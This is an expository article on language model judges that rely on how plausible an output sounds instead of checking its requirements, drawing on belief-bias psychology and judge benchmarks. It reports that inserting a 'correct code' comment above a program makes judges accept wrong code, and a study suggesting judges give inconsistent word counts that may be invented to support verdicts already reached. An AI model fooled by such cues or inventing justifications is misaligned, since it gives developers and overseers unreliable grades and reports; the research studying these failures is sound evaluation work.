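# Plausibility heuristics in language model judgement, and how model size affects them

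## What a judge is asked to decide, and how plausibility can stand in for it

A language model judge is a language model that reads an output, usually one written by another model, and gives a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, a score out of ten, or a preference for one answer over another. The verdict is supposed to depend on whether the output meets a requirement, such as giving the right answer, staying within a word limit or making a valid inference. Checking this can be hard, and a judge that uses the plausibility heuristic goes by how reasonable the output sounds instead. Researchers disagree about how much judges do this and whether larger models do it less.

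Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) give an example from information theory in *JudgeBench*, a benchmark for testing judges. The task is to find how many bits a noisy channel can carry when the noise has variance 1 and the total power at the output may not exceed 2. The capacity is ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. One response takes 2 as the signal power, does the arithmetic correctly and arrives at 0.7925 bits. But the limit of 2 applies to the output, which includes the noise. That leaves only 1 for the signal, so the correct answer is ½ log₂(2), or 0.5 bits.

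The wrong response looks correct. It names its quantities, its steps come in a sensible order, and its final figure is in a believable range. To catch the mistake, a judge has to reread the question and notice which power the limit applies to.

### What judges are for, and the forms they take

Developers use language models as judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and the older automatic metrics are crude. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare the wording of an output with that of a reference text, and they often agree poorly with human opinion on complex or creative tasks, as Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) point out in their survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*.

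Language model judges are most familiar as a way to score benchmarks and rank models. They also supply rewards in training, where a high score makes the trained model more likely to produce similar outputs. They can pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them, and they can monitor a deployed system by flagging outputs that break a rule. The effect of an error depends on the use. A judge that passes wrong answers inflates the score on a benchmark, while in training it rewards the model for convincing wrong answers.

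*JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging, in which the judge scores a single response, from pairwise judging, in which it picks the better of two, and listwise judging, in which it ranks a set. In pairwise judging, many judges are known to favour an answer because of its position, so Tan and colleagues present every pair twice, with the order swapped, and count a judge as wrong if its two verdicts conflict. A pairwise judge also has to choose one answer however low its standards are, so only pointwise verdicts can be used to tell whether it accepts answers too readily.

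Giving the judge a reference answer changes the task more than any of this, because the judge then mostly has to compare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends doing so for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which deals with the marking of students' mathematics, notes that scoring a solution against a reference still depends on spotting invalid logic and missing steps. In reference-free judging, the judge must work out the answer itself, find some way of testing the one it was given, or fall back on how that answer reads. The plausibility heuristic can affect the verdict most in this format. Unfortunately, this is also the format people need most, since a developer who already had the correct answers could often do without a judge.

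Judges also differ in the type of model used. A generative judge is an ordinary language model instructed to evaluate, and it can write out reasons before its verdict. A scalar reward model returns only a number. Its developers train it on pairs of responses in which people (or another model) preferred one, so that it learns to score the preferred response higher. It usually gives no explanation, and its criteria come from the preferences in its training data, so an outsider can learn what it responds to only by changing the input and seeing how the score changes. The categories overlap somewhat. *RubricBench* (2026) lists ArmoRM as a scalar reward model and RM-R1 as a generative one, but people use both to produce rewards.

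### Plausible, true, valid, compliant

"Is this a good answer?" can ask about at least four properties.

An output is plausible if it sounds reasonable to the reader, and true if it matches the facts. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. An output is compliant if it follows the instruction.

Compliance is the easiest of these to overlook. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the capital of Spain, where "1+1=2" is true but doesn't answer the question, and "Barcelona" answers it but is false. They want a judge to consider compliance before correctness, and to consider style only when both answers pass on those two. Some instructions are so definite that a short program can check them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) builds a test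 from 25 types of such instruction, for instance to write more than 400 words. A well-written essay of 300 words would fail that instruction. Most instructions are less definite, such as a request to put "A salesman is giving a presentation" into gender-neutral language. "A salesperson is conducting a slideshow" is fluent and gender-neutral, but it also makes an unrequested change by turning the presentation into a slideshow.

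Validity is harder to keep apart from truth, because people rarely meet one without the other. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, separate them with syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. Four of their examples cover every combination:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
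|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The valid argument about cats looks absurd, but its conclusion follows from its premises. If every canine were a cat and every canine were also a dog, then any canine would be both, so at least one dog would be a cat. (Bertolazzi and colleagues assume throughout that no category is empty, so there is at least one canine.) The first premise is false, but validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true.

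Both arguments in the left-hand column end with "some dogs are canines", but only one of them establishes it. A judge who reads only the conclusion has to give both the same verdict, and so will be wrong about one.

Two groups of researchers use "plausible" differently. Bertolazzi and colleagues call a conclusion plausible when it is true in the real world. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, use the word for how well an explanation reads as a rationale, whether or not its claims are true. The difference hardly matters in the dogs and cats example, where everyone knows the facts and the true statement is the one that sounds right, but it matters a great deal in the noisy channel example, where the false answer sounds fine.

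### Belief bias in people

Psychologists studied this confusion long before there were language models to test. They call it belief bias, which means that people tend to accept or reject an argument according to whether they believe its conclusion. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) set out to measure it more carefully than earlier studies had.

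In their first experiment, 24 undergraduates each read four passages of about 80 words, written like short news articles, on subjects such as police dogs and smoking. Each passage contained the two premises of a syllogism, and the students had to say whether a given conclusion followed. Their instructions were to assume everything in the passage was true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

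The experimenters made believable and unbelievable conclusions from the same material by swapping the terms. From "no cigarettes are inexpensive" and "some addictive things are inexpensive" it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is valid and easy to believe. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" gives an equally valid argument of the same form, but its conclusion is that some cigarettes are not addictive. Pairing the swapped premises with the original, believable conclusion makes the argument invalid. A separate group had already rated the conclusions on a seven-point scale. They rated the believable ones near the top and the unbelievable ones, on average, about a point below the middle.

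Two further experiments followed, with 64 and 32 students. The percentages who accepted each type of argument were:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, 92% of the students accepted believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, 46% accepted it if the argument was valid and 8% if it was invalid. So these students could reason about logic, and to some extent they did, but much less when they already agreed with the conclusion.

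The later experiments addressed some obvious objections. In the second, one group saw the premises without the surrounding prose and another group did not have to explain their answers, but neither change made a significant difference. In the third, students were given sterner instructions to say yes if and only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Two thirds of them still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the experimenters wanted.

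Evans and colleagues concluded that people do check whether a conclusion follows from the premises, but that a separate, direct judgement of whether it is true also influences them. Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists later described a more general pattern, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier, related one instead, often without noticing. Here the hard question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the easier one is whether it is true.

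Whether people skip the hard question is less settled than that description suggests. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, set out two explanations of why logic affects people's judgements more when a conclusion is unbelievable. On the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if the conclusion is hard to believe. On the misinterpreted necessity account, they do check the logic but misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means. The premises of an invalid argument often neither prove nor contradict the conclusion, and a person who sees no contradiction may judge that the conclusion follows.

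Evans and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud, and the recordings gave some support to each side. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, students who mentioned only the conclusion sided with belief 70% of the time, against 30% for those who worked from the premises to the conclusion, which looks like substitution. But if disbelief sent people back to the premises, many more students should have gone back after an unbelievable conclusion than after a believable one. The share rose only from 27% to 31%, which Evans and colleagues judged far too small an increase to explain the difference in acceptance.

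*Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found that people were slower and less accurate when a syllogism's validity conflicted with belief. Someone who never looked at the logic would have no reason to slow down. So people can notice the conflict and still answer wrongly, and a wrong verdict alone doesn't show that they failed to check the logic. Language models show a similar bias on similar syllogisms, but similar verdicts are not evidence that the same process produced them.

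### Why a test has to set plausibility against the requirement

Judging by plausibility is a reasonable policy. A false claim usually conflicts with something the reader knows, and someone who can solve a problem is more likely to explain the solution coherently than someone who can't. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that most valid arguments people write down also have true premises, so a model may see few examples in its training text where validity and truth don't coincide. If they are right, a judge that treats arguments with believable conclusions as valid will be correct on most of the arguments it sees.

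That makes the habit hard to detect. In the first experiment of 1983, students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when they disagreed. A test with only the first kind of item would have made them look like good logicians. Similarly, a judge can score highly on ordinary outputs whether it checks carefully or not at all. We can distinguish these policies only with items on which they give different verdicts.

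Researchers have built such items in several ways. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) set polish against compliance with the instruction. For the largest group of their adversarial pairs, they took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar but clearly different one. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a human writer answered the other. The judge saw both outputs next to the original instruction, so the better-written one was very often an answer to the wrong question. The team also discarded candidate pairs that a set of ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. This makes the test demanding, but its error rate is a poor guide to how often a judge goes wrong in everyday use.

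Another limitation of these pairs is that the two outputs differ in many ways, including wording, length and content, so when a judge prefers the wrong one, it is not certain that polish was the reason. The judge might instead have misread the instruction.

A matched pair removes that doubt, because its two test items differ only in the feature whose effect the researcher wants to measure. The cigarette syllogisms come close, since they use the same words in the same form and differ only in believability. Cai and colleagues apply the idea to judges that look at images. They keep the image, the question and the proposed answer fixed, and show the judge the answer either alone or with an explanation that supports it. The explanation doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so any change in the verdict comes from the added text.

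An explanation makes the item longer, and it looks like reasoning even if it contains none. Cai and colleagues therefore include two controls: a generic passage about examining the image carefully, with no information about the answer, and a real explanation borrowed from a different question. A judge that can be swayed by length alone should respond to these too. The comparison covers 84 correct answers as well as 96 incorrect ones. If an explanation makes a judge accept more wrong answers, the judge may have become worse at telling right from wrong or only more willing to say yes, and results on wrong answers alone can't distinguish the two.

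JudgeBench, the source of the channel problem, pairs a correct and an incorrect response from the same model to the same question, so neither should have much of an advantage in tone or format. A judge that does badly on these pairs can't find the error, but this isn't evidence that plausibility misled it, because the two responses are about equally plausible.

### What "scale" can mean

The claim that larger judges rely less on plausibility is hard to test by comparing small models with large ones, because models rarely differ in size alone.

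Model size means the number of parameters, the values that a network learns in training. It is distinct from a model's generation, its training method and how much it reasons before answering. Developers release new model families every few months, with new data and methods, and a small recent model can outperform a much larger old one. Two models of equal size may have had very different instruction or reward training. The same model can also answer at once or write out a long chain of reasoning first.

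Bertolazzi and colleagues' results show how easily the effect of model size gets mixed up with the effects of generation and training. They measure the content effect, which is how far a judge's accuracy on validity depends on whether the conclusion is believable, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). When the models answered directly, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348, while Qwen3-4B, with an eighth of the parameters, showed a weaker bias at 0.194. This doesn't show that small size protects against belief bias, because Qwen3 is a later generation and its developers trained it to produce long reasoning traces, which they had not done with Qwen2.5. We can't tell from this comparison which of these made the difference. People probably make the opposite mistake more often, when they compare last year's small model with this year's large one and credit the improvement to size.

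Commercial models are also hard to compare by size, because most of their makers don't publish parameter counts. Names such as "mini", "Flash" and "Pro" suggest an order within a family, but they are product tiers, and outsiders don't know how much the models differ in size. Of the 14 judges that Cai and colleagues tested, eight have known sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and six are commercial models. The team set reasoning to the lowest level that each commercial service offered, which limits how much a difference in reasoning could be mistaken for a difference in size.

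The cleanest evidence about the effect of size comes from comparing models that differ only in parameter count and share the same family, generation, training recipe and reasoning setting. These comparisons usually include only three or four models, most of them far smaller than the ones companies now use as judges.

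## Whether judges check the stated requirements

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues tested whether judges overlook stated requirements, which needs to be established before asking whether larger judges do so less often. They used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of outputs in which one output follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In its adversarial pairs, the output that doesn't follow the instruction is the more polished one.

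The natural set contains 100 pairs from existing collections of human preferences, which the team edited until one output in each pair was objectively better. The other 319 pairs are adversarial.

### When the better-written output fails

In the largest adversarial group, 134 pairs, the polished output answers a similar instruction from the same dataset. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for outputs that looked good but were unhelpful or wrong. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong, and only 47 pairs were kept. The researchers wrote the remaining 46 themselves. Experts who labelled the pairs agreed with each other 94% of the time, so ambiguity can't explain many of the judges' errors.

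GPT-4 was the best judge in the study. Its accuracy, in percent, depended a lot on the type of pair and on the prompt:

| Prompt | Natural | Similar instruction, from dataset | Similar instruction, by GPT-4 | Bad output, by GPT-4 | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better output | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| The same, with rules | 95.5 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Rules, plus its own criteria and its own answer | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 |

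With the plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on nearly all the natural pairs, but on the largest adversarial group it was right only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon scored below 50% on the adversarial set as a whole. For ChatGPT this is partly because the team kept the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got wrong, but they didn't use Llama 2 or Falcon to select pairs. Scores below 50% suggest that these judges favoured something about the failing outputs, rather than just being unable to tell which output was better.

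The rules in the second row are general advice, such as to prioritize whether the output honestly executes the instruction. Adding them raised GPT-4's accuracy on the largest group by more than 14 points. The model was the same, so in many of the cases it had got wrong, it must have been able to detect that the output answered a different instruction. It probably gave too much weight to polish when the prompt asked only for the "better" output.

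The rules helped much less with the bad outputs that GPT-4 had written, raising accuracy by about one point. Those outputs mostly address the right instruction but get it wrong, so a reminder to check the instruction doesn't help much. The most elaborate prompt, in which GPT-4 first listed criteria and wrote its own answer, did worse than the plain prompt on this group. The drop was about two of the 47 pairs and could easily be chance.

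Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to test correctness instead of compliance. They had GPT-4o answer questions with known answers several times each, and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably produce the right answer will also struggle to recognise it. The resulting 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers consist of 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

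The programs that graded the answers sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format, so a judge could have scored well by spotting odd formatting, without checking anything. To prevent this, the team had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers too, and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program.

Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. The scoring is strict. Judges see each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as errors, so a judge that always picked the first response would score zero. The pairs may also be especially hard for GPT-4o, since they come from questions it sometimes gets wrong.

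Judges mostly failed to find the error on JudgeBench, and some judges on LLMBar preferred the output that contained the error. Both sets of results come from models that developers have since replaced.

### Judging one requirement at a time

Several benchmarks from 2026 list the requirements and have the judge assess each one, because a preference between two outputs doesn't show which requirement the judge missed.

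*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Both sentences are grammatical and read nicely, but "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain an "e".

The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 requirements in total. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because a stronger one would have met nearly every requirement and left few failures for the judges to find. Human annotators labelled each requirement "yes" (met), "partial" or "no". The judges received each response with its full list of requirements and labelled each requirement. Their prompt included an instruction not to reward fluency or style where a response violated a requirement.

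Of the 653 requirements, 555 have the label "yes". A judge that answered "yes" every time would therefore be right 85% of the time, and this makes the accuracy figures look quite different:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 |
| Always "yes" (calculated from the labels) | 0.850 | 0.306 |
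| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 |

Only three of the 11 configurations tested were more accurate than a judge that always says "yes", each by less than one percentage point. Macro-F1 is more informative here because it gives the three labels equal weight, so the 33 "partial" cases count as much as the 555 "yes" cases. It is the average of the labels' F1 scores, each of which combines how many of the label's true cases the judge found with how often the judge was right when it used that label. Every judge had a higher macro-F1 than the constant "yes", so they were detecting some of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, although it was less accurate overall than the constant "yes". Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.051 for every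 model tested both with and without it.

Most judges labelled "partial" cases "yes" more often than "partial". We would expect errors in this direction if judges give a response that reads well credit for what it leaves out. However, there are only 33 of these cases, and even a careful reader can find it hard to tell whether a response partly or fully meets a requirement.

Lee and colleagues also rewrote the responses, either changing the wording slightly or rearranging the content. In the example, the sunlight "shimmers on a tranquil pond" instead. People checked that every label stayed the same, so a judge checking the requirements should have given the same verdicts. Verdicts changed for 4% to 8% of the requirements, depending on the judge. For most judges, verdicts changed from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

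So a neutral change of wording matters fairly little. This doesn't show whether judges resist polish, because the rewritten responses were about as good as the originals. Testing that would take a rewrite that made a response more impressive without fixing its failures.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used failures from ordinary model outputs because they consider mismatches like those in LLMBar artificial. Each of the 3,486 items has an instruction, a response and one requirement, and the judge must say whether the response meets that requirement.

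Models did most of the labelling. Four judges marked each response against its whole checklist, and the team dropped every requirement on which all four agreed. The same judges then assessed the remaining requirements one at a time and gave reasons. The 2,034 requirements on which they now agreed became the easy set. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the reasons and gave their own verdicts on those still in dispute. The 1,452 on which these two agreed became the hard set.

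GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks use as their judge, scored 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard one. These scores are balanced accuracies, the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that marks every requirement as met scores 50%. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56%, GPT-5.1 scored 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%.

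The score for o3 is hard to interpret because o3 helped set the labels. People checked a sample of 160 labels from both sets and agreed with 85%. If that rate also holds for the hard set, a judge that always agreed with people would score only about 85%, so the differences between the top judges mean little. The low scores are more informative, but they come from requirements that strong judges had already disagreed about twice, and GPT-4o would do much better on an ordinary sample.

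Judging each requirement separately seems to reduce errors. Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they saw one requirement at a time than when they marked a whole checklist at once, and that explicit reasoning also helped. Doing both made the results of different judges more alike. The construction of the easy set also suggests that separate judgements help, because four judges who had disagreed over a checklist agreed on 2,034 of its items when they judged them individually. Some of that agreement may have come from asking a second time or from asking for reasons. In LLMBar, having GPT-4 list criteria for a good output before choosing raised its average on the adversarial pairs only from 80.8% to 82.0%.

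Judging requirements individually and giving reasons first isn't a full solution. GPT-4o did both and still scored 56% on the hard set.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses human labels to test judges both on assessing single responses and on ranking several. This is closer to how developers use judges in training than most judge benchmarks, which give a better and a worse response to each instruction and so measure only preferences.

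### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge's explanation may not show whether it checked a requirement. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) examined how consistent these explanations are for two kinds of human resources text, performance reviews and career statements. Four models each wrote texts from 80 invented employee profiles, and the same models then judged all 320 texts. Each judge assessed every text 90 times against a list of yes-or-no questions and justified each answer.

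The verdicts hardly ever changed, with agreement above 99%, but the justifications varied more. For each question, Shergadwala extracted the main piece of evidence from the justification and measured how often the most common version appeared. The figure was 19% for the question of whether a review had at most 200 words. Judges kept giving the same verdict on a review while giving different word counts. The figure was 96% when they had to find project examples in the text.

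Shergadwala concludes that the judges make up a count to support a verdict they have already reached. If so, they clearly aren't checking the requirement. But the results also fit judges that estimate length imprecisely. The method treats 155 words and 156 words as different evidence, so a judge whose count was off by one each time would look very inconsistent. In the paper's own example, a judge counts 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and both are under the limit. A judge with a rough sense of length could answer this question correctly in every run while giving a different count each time.

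Comparing the verdicts with the real word counts could have helped decide between these explanations, but the study measured only consistency. It does show that a precise figure in a justification is poor evidence that the judge counted anything. It recommends using ordinary code to check word limits, file formats and exact phrases, and reserving language model judges for matters such as tone and meaning. This advice seems right under either explanation.

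### Programs with comments added

Running a program can settle whether it meets most of its requirements. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read the code without running it.

Their opening example is a program that should print how many prime numbers there are up to 300. It tests each number for divisors, but it starts from 1 and stops at the first divisor. Since 1 divides everything, no number counts as prime, and the program prints 0 instead of 62. The judge calls the program wrong, but when the researchers add a comment at the top attributing the code to an expert, the judge calls it correct.

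The effect in this example is larger than average. Across the test set, comments of this type lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on wrong programs by 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the programming language. They made almost no difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A blunter comment worked much better. The team took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong submission for each problem. They removed all existing comments and then inserted the words "correct code" at the top. The program itself stayed the same, so each program with and without the comment forms a matched pair. The judges reasoned in writing before they gave a verdict. For Python, the percentages changed as follows:

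| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 → 92.2 | 63.1 → 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 → 88.1 | 63.5 → 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 → 82.8 | 80.7 → 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 → 83.3 | 83.5 → 58.1 |

All four judges accepted more programs, both correct and wrong, when the comment "correct code" appeared above them. The comment should have had no effect, since anyone can type it above a wrong program. It raised overall accuracy for Claude and Llama because both had been rejecting too many correct programs, and the gain on those was larger than the loss on wrong ones. Much of the change was therefore a general increase in acceptance, which tests on wrong programs alone wouldn't have shown.

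Some of the other changes reduced acceptance. When the team added comments describing a different task, GPT-4o accepted only 60.5% of the correct Python programs, even though it was also given the real task description. Comments that presented the author as a beginner also reduced acceptance, but by less.

Replacing meaningful variable names with random strings of 24 letters mostly made judges more willing to accept a program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rejection rate for wrong Python programs, for example, fell from 80.7% to 69.0%. People generally find such names harder to read, so it seems that what makes a program look right to a model can differ from what makes it look right to a person. Adding enough unused functions had a similar effect. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected only 47% of the wrong programs. But the additions also made the programs several times longer, and Moon and colleagues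 acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the unused functions from that of length.

They also tried having Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before it scored a program. This cut the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong programs from 11.7 points to 6.7, but it also lowered accuracy on programs without added comments from 71.6% to 66.8%, so it isn't much of a remedy. Running the prime number program would have shown that it prints 0.

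### Documents that are no longer in force

The judges in the code study are now fairly old. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the requirement that any document an answer cites was in force on the date in question. This requirement is easy to state but also easy to overlook, because a citation to an outdated standard looks as credible as a citation to the current one.

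The documents are RFCs, the technical standards of the internet, and their publisher keeps an exact index of which ones replace others. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote a question about which document specified something on a given date, with an answer that wrongly cited the replaced document. They matched this wrong answer with three correct ones. The first cited the new document, and the second cited the old document but gave a date before its replacement existed. The third cited an old document from a different pair, in which the newer document had updated the old one without replacing it.

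The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentences saying that one had replaced the other, so the judges had to infer it. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason. This mattered because Gemini, Claude and Gemma also objected to around two in five of the answers that cited the new document, for reasons unrelated to whether it was in force.

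An earlier pilot shows why the correct answers are necessary. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the leading commercial models. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same documents for dates when they were still in force. It rejected old documents regardless of the date in the question. After the researchers added two worked examples to its prompt, the false alarms fell to five.

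The four judges in the main study had few problems with dates. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 errors from the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and Gemma 4 26B caught 31. Each also wrongly flagged between six and nine of the 48 documents that a newer document had only updated.

All of those wrongly flagged documents had nearly the same title as the newer one. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 replacements that kept their title and only two of the 15 that changed it. The judges therefore seem to have taken resemblance as a sign that one document replaced another. That often works for RFCs, which tend to repeat the title and much of the abstract of the document they replace. It would work less well for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the agreement it changes. The researchers noticed this pattern only after running the tests, and some of the groups they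 compared contain only six or seven items.

### What happens when a record has gaps

Developers often give a judge a record of which documents have replaced which. When the researchers supplied the correct record, each judge caught at least 47 of the 48 errors, and false alarms about updated documents fell to zero for every judge except Claude, which still raised four. Looking up the documents in the record would have caught every error, so these scores are weak evidence of the judges' ability.

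The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. For 24 of the outdated documents, it now wrongly gave the status as "in force", although the judges still had both texts and could have caught the error as before. The table gives the number of these 24 errors that each judge caught:

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning |
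|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer errors with the faulty record than with no record. In most of the cases they missed, they passed the answer without objection. The wording "no replacement recorded" is literally true of the faulty record, but it helped the judges catch few of the errors that the faulty record had made them miss.

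Warning that the record was incomplete restored most of them for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, as did labelling it an unverified note. The false alarms also returned. With the warning, false alarms about updated documents rose from zero to eight for GPT-5.5 and from zero to six for Gemini, as many as each had raised from the texts alone. Claude's rose from four to seven. The record was correct about all of these documents, so a judge that compared it with the texts case by case would have had no reason to flag more of them. The warning seems to have made these judges rely on the texts again, with the same mistakes as before. Gemma stayed close to the record even with the warning.

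It isn't clear that this is the plausibility heuristic. The prompt presented the record as the result of a lookup, and nothing suggested that it had gaps, so trusting it was defensible. Shah and colleagues say that they can't tell why the judges behaved this way. They also tried giving the judges another reason to choose from, for cases in which the record conflicted with the other evidence. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors, but its answers never stated that the document had been replaced. So Gemini could detect the conflict in many of the cases it had passed without comment, much like the people who slow down over a syllogism and still get it wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemma seldom used the option, and Claude never did.

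With only 24 errors, a few items can change the results. The researchers repeated the main comparison with a second random set of deletions, and every judge again lost catches and gained none. But half of the errors were the same in both sets, so the result is based on 36 different replacements. They tested the warning on the first set only, and Claude's improvement from nine to 17 wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. All the documents also come from a single collection.

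Differences between the judges are especially uncertain. Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts in the pilot, but lost eight of 17 in the main study, where the researchers deleted different replacements. Most of that difference came from which replacements they deleted. The evidence for a drop within each judge is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the four. The sizes of three of the judges are also unknown, so the study can't show whether larger judges depend less on the record.

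## The view that judges confuse plausible with correct

The tests so far show that judges miss requirements, including some they could have checked, but not why. One explanation is that a language model represents "this is plausible" in much the same way as "this is correct". Plausibility would then affect the verdict even when the model is asked only about correctness and does try to check it.

The best evidence for this view comes from logic problems, where researchers can vary plausibility and correctness separately. Some also used models with published parameters, so they could examine and change the internal calculations, which outsiders can't do with most commercial judges.

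### Where the sense of plausibility comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). People mostly write about things that can happen, so a model predicts better if it has learned what usually happens. The trained model gives every possible next word a probability, and researchers score a whole sentence by adding the logarithms of these probabilities:

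log P(sentence) = Σ log P(word | all earlier words)

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared such scores for pairs of sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both contain the same words, so a model can't choose between them by how common the words are. Five models gave the possible version the higher score in 93% to 98% of the pairs. When the odd version was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they preferred the likelier version 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people's average ratings. In a wider set of seven models, this figure rose with model size, so a larger judge probably has a better sense of plausibility, which could mislead it.

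Those models had only learned to predict words, whereas developers also train judges to follow instructions. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compares three 7-billion-parameter models with and without this extra training. On the nanny pairs, the original models gave the more likely sentence a higher score 71% to 82% of the time, and the instruction-trained versions did so 71% to 74% of the time. On the laptop pairs, every version was right at least 93% of the time. Instruction training therefore made the scores a weaker guide to plausibility in some cases, but they still tracked it.

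The estimate also depends on context. "The girl had a little beak" is an odd sentence unless the girl is dressed as a canary for Halloween. In 90% to 99% of such items, the models gave the surprising word a higher probability after a sentence that made sense of it than after one that didn't. An explanation is also context, so it might make a wrong answer seem more likely in the same way, although Kauf and colleagues didn't test this.

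There are two reasons to be careful with these results. When the researchers asked the models directly about plausibility, two of the three did no better than chance with any prompt, so a model can have information about plausibility that doesn't reach its answer. The scores also reflect much besides plausibility, such as sentence length and word frequency. In the 2022 study, the plausible and implausible versions of a sentence shared their words, so their scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.95, while people's ratings of the two versions had no positive correlation.

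Kauf and colleagues also found that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could detect plausibility in the middle and late layers. These states therefore represent plausibility more directly than the models' raw probabilities suggest. The result does not show whether this information affects judgements of correctness.

### Content effects on logic problems

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave language models and people three kinds of logic problem in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. The easiest was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The logical completion is that seas are smaller than puddles, which is false in the real world. Both models and people did well, and neither was significantly less accurate when the logical answer was false.

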